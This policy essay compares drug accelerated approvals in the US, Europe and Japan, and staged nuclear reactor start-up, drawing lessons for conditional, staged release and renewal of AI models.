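Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Patients receive a single dose, which costs $3.2 million. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 for young children who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, treated children gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and children on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

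The FDA nevertheless converted the approval to a regular one for patients who can walk, and added an accelerated approval for those who cannot. Some secondary measures had improved, such as the time a child took to stand up. Parents said these gains mattered to them, but the trial was not designed to determine whether the gains were real.

Several patients then died of acute liver failure. In 2025 the FDA, under new leadership, asked the manufacturer, Sarepta, to stop all shipments, and Sarepta at first refused. The agency had skipped its own withdrawal procedure, so parents who wanted the treatment had no chance to comment, and many protested. The FDA then backed down and allowed treatment to continue for patients who can walk.

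Kaltenboeck and colleagues treat this as a lesson in following procedure, which is only partly right, because a procedure that takes several months is of little use when patients are dying now. The FDA needed a quick, temporary halt with stated reasons and an early chance to reply. It would have done better to act earlier, when the trial missed its main goal. If the FDA had left the approval conditional, it could have demanded another study and kept the faster withdrawal procedure available for every patient group. It gave up those options under pressure from families with no good alternative. Because Elevidys is a one-time treatment, stopping shipments could not help the nearly 1,000 people who had already received it.

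Sarepta had reason to expect the FDA to tolerate a late trial. In 2016 the agency approved the company's first Duchenne drug, Exondys 51, which is meant to restore a missing muscle protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought dystrophin had to reach at least 10% of its normal level to predict a benefit, and patients in the trials reached less than 1%. Sarepta missed the date for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. A later inspector general's report examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, which BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* names as Exondys 51, Makena and the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. In all three cases the FDA had overridden objections from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. A regulator that approves a drug on such weak evidence has shown that it is reluctant to refuse, and the company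 can expect the same reluctance when the follow-up trial is late.

### The reform of December 2022

Aduhelm finally moved Congress to act. The FDA's advisers voted against the drug in November 2020. The following June the agency approved it anyway by the accelerated route, and three advisers resigned. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act became law on December 29, 2022, too late for Makena, because Congress exempted withdrawals already in progress. It made three main changes:

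- The FDA may require the confirmatory trial to be under way when it grants the approval.
- Companies must report on the trial every 180 days instead of once a year.
- The FDA may use a faster procedure to withdraw an approval.

By 2025 the FDA had issued guidance on the details. A trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has begun to enrol patients and shows progress towards finishing on time. Companies can get exemptions only in limited circumstances and must justify them. To withdraw an approval, the agency must give the company notice and clear reasons, and allow an appeal and public comment. Drug labels must now describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit.

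Kaltenboeck and colleagues reviewed the results for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses whether drugs are worth their prices. Much of their evidence is informed opinion, drawn from interviews with 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other bodies. Insurers like the rule on starting trials earlier, and manufacturers mostly accept it because it helps them recruit participants before the drug goes on sale. The best evidence is the case of Pepaxto, whose maker contested the withdrawal under the new procedure and lost in seven months. Avastin, the faster of the two old cases, took 11 months, so the improvement over it is modest.

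The FDA has also withdrawn more accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, with six between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. The reform doesn't explain the whole increase. Three months before the law passed, the inspector general found that half of all withdrawals since 1992 had happened since January 2021. Officials had already started to press companies harder using their existing powers.

A faster withdrawal procedure helps only once someone decides to start it. Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease, failed its confirmatory trial, and in 2024 the FDA refused to grant it full approval but left it on sale while considering more data. The FDA asked the company to withdraw the drug only in 2025, after finding further safety problems, and the company agreed.

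The rule on starting trials earlier is hard on small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The company had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling the faster-review voucher it would receive when the FDA approved the drug. The FDA approved it in September 2025 and let the company start enrolling patients in the trial in early 2026.

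The ICER review also finds that the FDA has no process for learning why a surrogate endpoint failed to predict a drug's benefit, that many patients do not know their drug's benefit is still unconfirmed, and that staff cuts make it uncertain whether the agency can enforce the new rules. Missing a deadline for a required trial still does not automatically start a withdrawal. The review suggests that it should, unless the company has an acceptable excuse.

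### What other regulators can take from these cases

The follow-up study should be running before the product goes on sale, with enough participants already enrolled that it doesn't need to recruit people who could buy the product instead. Genentech's trials were under way at approval and produced an answer in 21 months, while Folotyn's were not under way and have still not produced one. For an AI model, this would mean agreeing before launch on what data to collect, which outside researchers to involve and what access they will have.

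The approval should state in numbers what result would end it. Requiring Avastin to delay disease progression by at least three months, or to lengthen survival, would have settled most of the dispute over the drug before it began. The approval should also name the groups that the study will analyse separately, so that the company cannot search for a favourable one afterwards, as Covis did.

Deadlines should bind the regulator as well as the company. The FDA had no deadline in the Makena case, although the drug's maker had to respond within weeks. Whether the product stays on sale during an appeal matters just as much. Makena and Avastin for breast cancer both did, so a company could profit from delay even if it expected to lose. A regulator could instead let existing users continue during an appeal but bar new ones, which would reduce both the harm and the reward for stalling.

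The Elevidys case shows that regulators need a separate power of suspension that can be used and reviewed quickly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models overnight, but it published no reasons and offered no set procedure for a reply. The Elevidys case is also a reason not to grant permanent approval after a study has missed its main goal. If the result is ambiguous, the regulator can extend the conditions and ask a more precise question.

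The terms of approval should include a plan for winding down use of the product. Covis asked for 21 weeks at the end, when any extension looked like a favour to the company. If the period had been set at approval, doctors and patients would have known what to expect. Other public bodies that pay for the product should also decide in advance what they will do after a withdrawal, because Medicare's decision to keep covering Avastin weakened the effect of the revocation.

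Finally, regulators need a penalty for lateness that is smaller than withdrawal. The FDA could hardly take Exondys 51 from boys with a fatal disease because Sarepta had missed a deadline, and Sarepta presumably knew it. Fines that rise each month, a lower price or a ban on new customers would all be easier to impose, and a company is more likely to believe a threat that the regulator can realistically carry out.

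## Do approvals that expire work better than approvals that must be withdrawn?

An accelerated approval in the United States lasts until the FDA withdraws it, so a company whose trial is late or has failed gains from any delay. When an approval has an end date, the company must apply to keep its product on sale, and the product leaves the market if the company doesn't. Europe and Japan approve some medicines this way, and several of those approvals have ended.

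### The case for an end date

If a confirmatory trial is three years late, FDA officials who want to act have to start withdrawing the approval. If the approval were about to expire, they could wait for the company to explain why it should be extended.

Expiry also moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. When an approval must be withdrawn, an unclear result helps the company, because the regulator cannot show that the product has failed. When an approval expires, the company must prove that the product works to keep selling it, so an unclear result counts against it. Doctors, patients and insurers also know the expiry date years ahead and can plan for it.

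The main objection to approvals that expire is that good products could leave the market because officials are slow. In the earlier example of a risky AI model, each month the model spent off the market after a clean pilot, while officials finished their review, would lose about 5.4 units of benefit. If the developer never ran the pilot, each extra month on the market would lose 11. An approval should therefore lapse if the company is late but continue if the regulator is. Japan's rules come closer to this than Europe's.

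### One year at a time in Europe

The European Commission's regulation requires only an interim report on the promised studies for the yearly renewal of a European conditional authorisation. The committee at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) checks that the benefits still outweigh the risks, and can keep or change the studies and their deadlines. A company that applies on time keeps its approval while the renewal is under review.

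A European approval lapses by itself only if the company fails to apply for renewal. To end it against the company's wishes, the Commission has to refuse to renew it, which can be as hard as withdrawing a drug.

The annual renewal also comes long before most of the evidence. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* examined 26 cancer drugs with a total of 35 obligations, most of which were large late-stage trials. A drug's last obligation was due a median of 3.95 years after approval, and for nine drugs it was due after more than five years. A typical company thus goes through three renewals before its final results are due. The drug industry's European association, EFPIA (2015), complained that annual renewals take administrative effort and overlap with regular safety reports. The complaint is reasonable, because officials have little to decide at a renewal when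 no new evidence is due.

Use of the scheme has grown quickly. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* reports 89 conditional authorisations by the end of 2023, 42 of them in the last four years. An early EMA review found 30 authorisations and no revocations or suspensions, according to a summary reposted on the investors' forum Belegger.nl (*Kiadis Pharma Oktober op naar de 15 euro*). That could mean the agency chose its medicines well or was reluctant to remove them.

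The annual renewals did not make companies meet their obligations on time. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis, 2020) compared 21 cancer indications at the EMA and the FDA. After a median of just over seven years, 61% of the European obligations and 40% of the American ones were delayed. The EMA also accepted confirmatory studies without a comparison group for 75% of indications, compared with 29% at the FDA.

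### Translarna: ten years of one-year approvals

Translarna treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy in patients with a particular type of genetic fault. It received conditional authorisation on July 31, 2014. In September 2023 the EMA's committee recommended against renewing the authorisation, and it confirmed that view in January 2024 after a re-examination.

The Commission then declined to adopt the opinion and asked the committee to look again at all the evidence, including patient registries, which record how patients fare in ordinary care (Action Duchenne's *PTC Therapeutics announces European Commission returns Translarna opinion to CHMP for re-evaluation*). The committee recommended against renewal again in June and October, according to the charity Muscular Dystrophy UK. The Commission refused renewal on March 28, 2025, because nobody had confirmed that the medicine worked (EMA's *Translarna*).

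A one-year approval had lasted more than ten and a half years, including 18 months after the first negative opinion. By comparison, the FDA took 11 months to withdraw Avastin's breast cancer approval after proposing to do so, and 30 months to withdraw Makena's approval. According to the drug's manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics (2025), the Commission indicated that individual EU countries could still allow the drug's use even after the refusal.

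The Commission had some reason to ask about registries, since patients had been taking Translarna for almost a decade. But a company can usually find another set of data for the committee to consider, and under the European rule its product stays on sale during the review.

### Ocaliva: a revocation that a court paused

The EU revoked its approval of the liver drug Ocaliva. The drug had received conditional authorisation in December 2016 because it lowered two blood markers of liver damage. In the confirmatory trial, patients on Ocaliva died, needed a liver transplant or suffered liver failure at almost the same rate as patients on placebo (the hazard ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no difference).

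The Commission asked the EMA for a special review instead of waiting for a renewal date. The EMA's committee recommended revocation on June 27, 2024, and the Commission revoked the authorisation on August 30. The president of the EU's General Court suspended the revocation on September 4 and lifted the suspension on November 26 (EMA's *Ocaliva*). In the meantime, about 7,000 existing patients kept access to the drug and new patients could start it (BioWorld's *Advanz wins stay, keeps PBC drug Ocaliva on Europe market for now*).

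The public learned little about the court's reasons. Lawyers quoted in Pink Sheet's *Ocaliva* said the manufacturer, Advanz, would have had to show that revocation risked serious and irreparable harm. When a court pauses a revocation, the old approval stays in force. If an approval has expired, there is no decision to pause, so a judge would have to order the regulator to extend it, which is probably a bigger step. Expiry does not give Europe this advantage in a disputed case, because refusing to renew an approval is itself a decision.

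The EMA sensibly treated new and existing patients differently. It told doctors not to start new patients on Ocaliva outside a clinical trial, but the company could keep supplying existing patients through special programmes. The EU also acted before the FDA, which left Ocaliva on sale until 2025. But the EU did so by withdrawing the approval, a step that an end date is supposed to make unnecessary.

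### One long term in Japan

Since 2014 Japan has offered time-limited approval for regenerative medical products, which contain living cells or genes and often vary in quality. Under the health ministry's *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (MHLW, 2024), early trials must confirm that the product is safe and give grounds to predict that it works. The ministry can then approve it for up to seven years, during which the company must confirm the benefit and apply again for full approval. If the follow-up study does not confirm the benefit, the approval expires.

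The evidence for initial approval can be very limited. HeartSheet, a treatment in which sheets grown from a patient's own muscle cells are placed on a failing heart, received approval after a trial in seven patients. The trial of Stemirac, a stem cell treatment for spinal cord injury, had 13 patients. Neither trial had a comparison group.

Three products have gone through the second application:

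| Product | First approval | End date | Second application | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet | September 18, 2015 | September 2020, extended to September 2023 | September 7, 2023 | Advisory council rejected it on July 24, 2024 |
| Collategene | March 26, 2019 | March 25, 2024 | May 31, 2023 | Company withdrew the application on June 27, 2024, and the approval lapsed |
| Stemirac | December 28, 2018 | December 27, 2025 | November 14, 2025 | Advisory committee backed full approval on October 15, 2026 |

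HeartSheet's maker, Terumo, needed the extension because signing contracts with hospitals took longer than expected and the company could not find enough patients in time. It applied again less than two weeks before the extended period ended. MHLW's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) compares 49 treated patients with 102 who received ordinary care. A smaller share of the treated patients had died (20% against 28%), but they were about ten years younger on average. After adjustment for such differences, the estimated rate of death from heart disease was 1.9 times as high in the treated group. The confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 4.4, so the study could not show whether HeartSheet was harmful, but it found no evidence that the treatment helped patients live longer.

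The council didn't need to prove harm, because Terumo had to show a benefit and could not. The council added that the original prediction of a benefit had not been inappropriate. Officials may find it easier to end an approval if they don't have to call it a mistake.

Collategene is a gene therapy for ulcers caused by blocked arteries. Its maker, AnGes, had planned to compare 120 treated patients with 80 others, but the follow-up survey did not reproduce the earlier trial results. The approval lasted three months past its end date because AnGes's application was still under review, and it lapsed when the company abandoned that application. A notice to health insurers, 厚生労働省's *「コラテジェン筋注用 4mg」の保険診療上の取扱いについて* (2024), told hospitals to stop using the product under public insurance and said remaining stock would be recalled promptly.

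Stemirac is the first product under the scheme to win backing for full approval. In the first trial, 12 of the 13 patients improved by at least one grade on a scale of spinal injury, though some patients recover partly without the treatment. The follow-up compared 90 treated patients with 179 others. The committee met in private, and neither the company nor the ministry had published the results by October 18, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初*. Outsiders therefore could not tell how demanding a test Stemirac had passed.

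Five more products have approvals that expire between 2028 and 2032. They include the gene therapy Elevidys and two treatments made from reprogrammed stem cells, which Japan approved in March 2026 (Jiji Press' *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell-Based Products* (2026)).

### What the end dates changed

In Europe, the end date mostly meant that the dispute took place over renewal instead of at a withdrawal hearing. The maker of the drug Translarna faced no formal withdrawal, but it still had 18 months to argue its case while the drug stayed authorised, and the European Medicines Agency had to defend the same conclusion several times. The company could easily meet the yearly deadline because it could apply for renewal without the missing evidence.

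Japan's longer term seems to have done more to get studies finished. All three companies completed a follow-up study and applied before their deadlines, although Terumo needed three extra years. The American approvals of Exondys 51 and Folotyn had no end date, and both drugs stayed on sale after their confirmatory trials fell behind. Three products are too few to prove that the end date made the difference, especially since the Japanese studies were small and did not assign patients to treatment at random, which made them easier to finish on time than stronger studies would have been.

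The Japanese companies could also charge for years before they had shown a benefit. Public insurance set Stemirac's price at about 15 million yen a dose in 2019. *Chuikyo Urges Rethink of Health Coverage for Conditionally Approved Regenerative Medicines* (Ebisawa, 2024) reports that members of Japan's health insurance council called for a rethink of coverage after the two failures. The council later backed halving the profit component in the price of such products, and new pricing rules followed in January 2026, according to headlines listed with Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet*. A lower price until the benefit is confirmed gives a company a reason to confirm it early, whereas an end date only discourages lateness.

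### Comparing Europe and America fairly

The higher share of obligations delayed in Europe (61%, compared with 40% in the United States) does not show that European renewals work worse than American withdrawals. Only four of the 21 indications in the matched study received a special early approval from both agencies. Another 12 received early approval from one agency and regular approval from the other, and four were approved by the FDA but never by the EMA. In addition, the EMA can grant conditional authorisation only to new products, whereas the FDA can also give accelerated approval to new uses of existing ones.

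A fair comparison would follow the same drugs, approved by each agency for the same patients and with the same gap in the evidence. It would use the same rule for both agencies to decide whether a study was late, and would count extended deadlines as delays. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues counted an obligation as fulfilled whenever the regulator removed it from its list, even if the company had never submitted results.

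The most important measures would be how long patients keep starting a drug after its study fails or becomes overdue, and how many start it in that time. Researchers would also have to account for companies that use one trial to satisfy both the American and European agencies, since a deadline set by the American agency can then also produce the results the European agency needs. A country that switched from one system to the other would provide better evidence, as long as it did not change its standards of proof at the same time.

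### An end date for AI models

AI companies replace their models much faster than drug companies replace drugs. Anthropic upgraded Fable 5 after five months, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the public rollout of GPT-5.6. The twelve-month approval in the Kestrel example would be too long, because the model could be obsolete before anyone had to answer the question that made its approval conditional. But with a term of one or two months, officials would spend their time on renewals with little new evidence, as in Europe.

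About six months would be a reasonable first term for a closed model whose safeguards are the main uncertainty. The developer could submit its record of attacks and bypasses after four months, and the regulator would have 30 days to decide, the same limit as in the US framework for reviewing models. That would leave a month for repairs or moving customers to another model. If the promised results were missing, the application would not count and the approval would lapse. If the regulator was late, existing customers could keep using the model, but the developer could not add new ones.

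However, a developer could avoid ever renewing a short-term approval by releasing a slightly different model every five months. The deadline should therefore be tied to the unanswered question, so that it still applies when a new model has essentially the same safeguards. The developer should also have to provide the results even if it retires the old model early.

Some harms, such as users' growing dependence on a model, take longer than six months to study. For these, the regulator could set a longer deadline that covers successive models and make each renewal depend on progress, such as recruiting enough participants. It should allow only one extension and publish its reasons for granting it, because developers have little reason to hurry if officials always extend the deadline.

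## What can AI regulators learn from the staged start-up of nuclear reactors?

An end date limits how long a product can stay in use before its maker has to defend it again. US nuclear regulators also limit how much power a new reactor may produce. The operator starts it at a tiny fraction of full power, tests it and raises the power in steps over several months. Low-power tests are usually limited to 5% of full power, which happens to match the 5% of full exposure in the worked example's pilot. Engineers can calculate how much safer a reactor is at 5% power, but nobody has worked out what 5% would mean for an AI model.

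### One licence or two

Until recently the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed commercial reactors by two routes. Under one of them, Part 50 of its rules, a company gets a construction permit, builds the plant and then needs an operating licence. The eCFR's *Issuance of operating license* requires the NRC to find, before issuing one, that construction is substantially complete, the company is qualified and there is "reasonable assurance" the plant will not endanger the public. A company can therefore spend billions before it learns whether it may operate the reactor.

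Part 52 offers a combined licence, which Utility Dive describes as a construction permit and an operating licence with conditions. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with a standard that the finished plant must meet before anyone loads fuel. The company knows these standards before it starts to build.

Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia received combined licences in February 2012. Nuclear News' *Vogtle-3 fuel load has begun* (2022) reports that the owners expected the pair to cost $14 billion and start up in 2016 and 2017, but the cost later passed $30 billion. The NRC independently verified all 398 items on Unit 3's list, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel*. On August 3, 2022, Unit 3 became the first reactor to get permission to load fuel and operate under a combined licence (NRC, 2022).

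### From fuel loading to full power

Some equipment can be tested only in a working reactor. Engineers need high steam flow to see whether the main steam valves close properly, and a running plant to see what happens when it suddenly loses all its electrical load. Engineers start reactors in stages to get this evidence at low risk.

The table follows the Vogtle licence in NRC's *Attachment to License Amendment No. 167 to Facility Combined License No. NPF-92* and gives typical tests for each stage.

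| Stage | Power allowed | Typical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading and pre-critical tests | No self-sustaining reaction | Do the control rods drop fast enough? Does the cooling system leak or vibrate? |
| First criticality and low-power tests | Up to 5% | How strongly do the rods slow the reaction? Does water circulate without the pumps? |
| Power ascension | Up to 100%, for testing only | Does the plant cope with losing outside power? Can the crew shut it down from outside the control room? |
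| Ordinary operation | Up to 100% | Routine checks |

A reactor is critical when each splitting atom causes, on average, exactly one more to split, so that the reaction sustains itself. Operators approach that point by slowly removing material that absorbs neutrons, the particles that split the atoms. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), a non-binding guide, recommends that operators keep the reaction from growing tenfold in less than a minute.

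The guide also recommends that engineers predict the results before each test and decide in advance what to do if a measurement differs. For power ascension, the predictions should use realistic values rather than the pessimistic ones from the accident analysis. A plant could easily do better than a pessimistic prediction while behaving in a way its designers do not understand.

The guide recommends hold points at about 25%, 50% and 75% of full power during the final increase in power for the most common type of reactor. Tennessee's Watts Bar 2 paused at 30%, 50% and 75% in 2016 and went through more than 40 tests, according to Power Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*. Vogtle 3 stopped at 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%, according to Georgia Power's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023).

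At the first of these plateaus, NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980) requires the inspector to check that the company has finished its tests, explained every anomaly and put the safety limits for the next level into effect. The company must also have projected its results to the next level and compared them with the plant's predicted performance. A reactor whose results are acceptable at 25% power but suggest problems at 50% should not pass this check.

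The two Vogtle units went through the same steps about a year apart:

| Milestone | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| NRC permits fuel loading | August 3, 2022 | July 28, 2023 |
| Fuel loading starts | October 2022 | August 17, 2023 |
| First criticality | March 6, 2023 | February 14, 2024 |
| Connection to the grid | April 1, 2023 | March 1, 2024 |
| Company reports the end of testing | July 28, 2023 | April 26, 2024 |
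| Commercial operation | July 31, 2023 | April 29, 2024 |

World Nuclear News' *Grid connection for Vogtle 4* gives the 2024 dates for criticality and grid connection, and Southern Company's *Vogtle Unit 4 enters commercial operation* (2024) gives the date for commercial operation. Unit 3 took 144 days from first criticality to the end of testing, and Unit 4 took 72. Unit 4 had the same design, and the crew already knew where problems had occurred in Unit 3.

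### Who lets the power rise

At Vogtle, the NRC made one formal finding, before fuel loading. After that, the company judged its own test results and could begin each later stage by notifying the NRC, without waiting for its approval.

These notices are short. In *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests*, Coleman (2023) told the NRC that Unit 3 had completed its tests successfully, but included no test data. The company sent the same notice for Unit 4 on a Friday evening, and that Sunday an NRC project manager told colleagues in an email, *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* (Gleaves, 2024), that the notice itself had authorised full-power operation. In its template for announcing the end of pre-critical tests, the NRC states that "no specific response" to the company's letter is required.

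These are weak hold points by the definition used so far, because the company can proceed without the regulator's acceptance. But the arrangement is stricter than that suggests. The NRC knew the test programme before it issued the licence, and it has inspectors stationed at the plant. Under the NRC's instructions for this reactor design, they must review at least four of the start-up test procedures. The company must report any breach of the staged limits within 24 hours. It also has a financial reason to be careful, because it could lose a very expensive reactor.

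Reactor owners also have a financial incentive to finish the tests, because they earn their full return only afterward. A drug company with an accelerated approval, by contrast, sells its product while the confirmatory trial drags on. Georgia Power expected to raise average retail rates by about 5% in the month after Unit 4 entered commercial operation, if state regulators agreed. The same incentive could lead an owner to rush the tests.

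Vogtle 3's start-up stopped for repairs. Before first criticality, the crew found vibrating pipes in the cooling system and, while fixing them, problems with a valve, a flange and the flow through the coolant pumps. In February 2023, Southern's chief executive said, "Let's not push it, let's fix it" (S&P Global). In June, with about 95% of the power ascension tests done, the company found a worn hydrogen seal in the generator, which delayed the start-up by another month (S&P Global).

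US law also contains a stricter model, the U.S. Code's *Temporary operating license*, under which the NRC itself must make findings before it authorises operation at each higher power level. An AI regulator would probably want something closer to this at first. Self-certification works at Vogtle because the NRC and the industry agree on what a good result looks like, having learned this from decades of start-ups.

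### Why the limits are 1% and 5%

Each limit lets a company begin testing before a particular hearing or review is complete. If opponents are contesting an operating licence under Part 50, the company can ask to test at up to 1% of full power while the hearing continues, and to operate further at less than full power. Under eCFR's *Emergency plans*, the NRC can license fuel loading and low-power testing at up to 5% of full power without reviewing whether state and local authorities could protect people living nearby, for example by evacuating them.

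The NRC defended that exemption in NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* (1988). The danger to the public comes mainly from fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, and a reactor that has run briefly at low power contains few of them. The amount of any one fission product is roughly proportional to

P × (1 − 2<sup>−t/h</sup>)

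where P is the reactor's power, t is how long it has run and h is the product's half-life. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid, has a half-life of eight days. After two weeks at 5% power, a reactor holds 5% × 70%, or about 3.5%, of the iodine-131 it would hold after months at full power. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so it simply accumulates with the energy produced. A reactor that has run for 18 months at full power contains nearly 800 times as much of it as one that has run for two weeks at 5%.

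Fission products also keep giving off heat after shutdown, and this heat can melt the fuel if cooling fails. The NRC calculated that ten hours after a typical reactor at 5% power lost its coolant, less than 10 gallons of water a minute would carry the heat away. The crew would also have more time to respond. Even in the worst case, the NRC expected at least ten hours to pass before radioactivity escaped into the containment building.

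Nearly 1,700 people and organisations commented on the rule. Some objected that low-power tests put inexperienced operators in charge of new equipment with undiscovered defects, and that some tests involve switching off safety systems on purpose. The NRC conceded much of this. It argued that mistakes may be more likely during start-up but do far less damage, so start-up is a good time to make them.

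Other critics pointed out that the Chernobyl reactor was at low power when it exploded in 1986. The NRC replied that the physics of US reactors prevents the same sudden surge in power. It added that Chernobyl had previously run at full power, so its core was already full of fission products. Low power makes a reactor safer only if fission products have not yet built up, a condition that is also important for AI.

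### Shoreham, Seabrook and Three Mile Island

The Shoreham reactor on Long Island shows what can happen when a company starts testing before it knows whether it will get full approval. The state, the county and a nearby town refused to support an evacuation plan because they thought nobody could evacuate the area safely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The company had asked for a licence to run the reactor at up to 5% of full power in June 1983, but a failure in its emergency diesel generators gave opponents a new issue to contest before the NRC. The company received the licence in July 1985.

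*Termination of Shoreham Nuclear Power Station Operating License* (Taylor, 1995) reports that Shoreham produced as much energy in about two years of intermittent tests as it would have in two days at full power. In February 1989 the plant's owner agreed with New York State never to operate it. The NRC granted a full-power licence anyway two months later.

Those two days' worth of operation had contaminated all or part of 13 piping systems outside the reactor vessel and made parts of the vessel radioactive. Decommissioning took from June 1992 to August 1994, and the fuel went to another plant in 33 shipments. Nothing had gone wrong in the tests, but they covered engineering questions, and the plant's real problem was evacuation, which more testing at 5% power could not have solved. When a commenter on the 1988 rule complained that Shoreham had been "irradiated unnecessarily", the NRC said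 it would deal with such questions case by case.

At Seabrook, in New Hampshire, low-power testing revealed a problem with the operators' discipline. The plant had a similar dispute over evacuation, and most of the comments on the 1988 rule were about whether it should open. It received a low-power licence in May 1989. On June 22 the crew turned off the main coolant pumps to check that heat alone would keep the water circulating. A steam valve malfunctioned, and the water in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, fell below the level at which the test procedure required a shutdown, but the operators carried on for several minutes. The NRC halted the low-power tests while it investigated and did not grant a full-power licence until March 1990.

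The public was in little danger, which is the reason for testing at such low power. But the episode showed that this crew would exceed a limit when it thought it understood the situation, which no inspection of pipes could have revealed. An AI regulator should likewise treat a developer's breach of its own test conditions as evidence about the developer, even if the model does no harm.

Three Mile Island 2, in Pennsylvania, passed its start-up tests. It first went critical on March 28, 1978, entered commercial service on December 30 and suffered a partial meltdown on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling.

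Start-up testing had come close to this problem. The same valve had opened by mistake the day after first criticality, and the company installed the light in response. Another warning came in September 1977 from Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, which was still in its start-up period. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The plant was at only 9% power, somebody noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core survived.

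The staged start-up at Davis-Besse worked as intended, revealing a dangerous combination of a faulty valve and an understandable operator error when it could do little harm. But the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania never got a clear warning. A power limit makes a failure survivable, but other plants benefit only if someone works out what the failure means and tells them. Similarly, if people bypass an AI model's safeguards during a staged release, reports of how they did it should go to every developer with similar safeguards.

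### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of nuclear licensing in Executive Order 14300. *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, from the industry trade association NEI, describes how the NRC and companies have since looked for ways to shorten reviews, as the order directs. The NRC has also added a third licensing route, Part 53, which Congress requested in 2019. It suits a wider range of designs, including reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The emergency planning rule has referred to Part 53 since March 30, 2026.

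In these changes, officials who want faster approvals cut the time for paperwork but kept staged start-up. The 1% and 5% provisions were still in the code in July 2026. Part 53 has its own operating licences and combined licences. eCFR's *Issuance of operating licenses* makes the operating licences subject to "any necessary testing" for health and safety. If someone petitions to change the terms of a combined licence, the NRC must decide whether immediate action is needed before the disputed fuel loading or low-power testing begins (eCFR).

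The Energy Department's reactor pilot programme is a bigger departure. Under another order of May 2025, the department authorises privately built test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. It chose 11 projects that August, and the order called for at least three reactors to go critical by July 4, 2026. A target date puts pressure on the people who should feel free to stop at a hold point. The department also promotes nuclear power, and Congress created the NRC in the 1970s because it no longer trusted one agency to both promote reactors and judge their safety. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, because it tests AI models and also promotes American business.

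### What could stand for power?

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology usually concern international inspection. In May 2023, for example, OpenAI's leaders proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most capable AI systems. Two economic models are closer to a staged start-up, although neither depends on the comparison with reactors. Guerreiro and colleagues would cap the number of users during a trial, and Koh and Sanguanmoo would cap the rate of growth.

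A regulator could turn at least four dials on an AI model:

| Dial | Low setting | High setting | Harm that the low setting does not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A few hundred vetted organisations | Everyone | One malicious or careless insider |
| Autonomy | A person approves each action | The model works alone for days | Dangerous information in a single answer |
| Tools | Text only | Live internet access, code and payments | A user who carries out the steps by hand |
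| Computing budget | Minutes of work per task | Thousands of copies running at once | Dangerous work that needs little computing |

Unlike reactor power, these four dials can't be combined into a single number. Suppose a developer admits 5% of the expected users but lets each of them use 20 times the normal amount of computing. Total use is then the same as at full release, and each user can attempt much harder tasks. A licence that limited only the number of users would allow this. The licence should set all four dials at each stage and, as a rule, raise one at a time. If a developer adds users and internet access in the same week and misuse doubles, nobody will know which change caused the increase.

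Another feature of the Vogtle licence worth copying is that it let the reactor run at 100% during power ascension, but only for testing. Similarly, a regulator could let a developer try a model's most autonomous setting on test accounts while customers stay on a less autonomous one.

### A plateau test for an AI model

Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the hypothetical model that is good at finding software flaws, wants to admit another 3,000 organisations after three months with 300 vetted ones. If the regulator copied the NRC's method, the developer would have filed three predictions before the first stage began: the number of confirmed safeguard bypasses per million requests, the hours it would take to notice one, and the share of legitimate work the classifiers would wrongly block. The regulator would compare the results with the predictions and ask for a new forecast for 3,300 organisations.

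A result that is much better than the forecast should also delay the expansion. If the developer expected 20 bypasses and found none, the safeguards may be excellent, or the monitoring may be missing the bypasses. Planting fake attackers among the customers would help show which is true.

Reactor tests that simulate emergencies adapt well to AI. Engineers at a nuclear plant cut off outside power to see whether the backups start. An AI developer could switch off its classifiers for a group of test accounts to see whether account monitoring alone catches testers posing as attackers. Nuclear plants also test whether operators can shut down the reactor from outside the control room. Similarly, an AI developer could practice withdrawing a model from one customer, then from one country, without its usual administrative tools. Such a drill would have been useful to Anthropic before the export order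 of June 2026.

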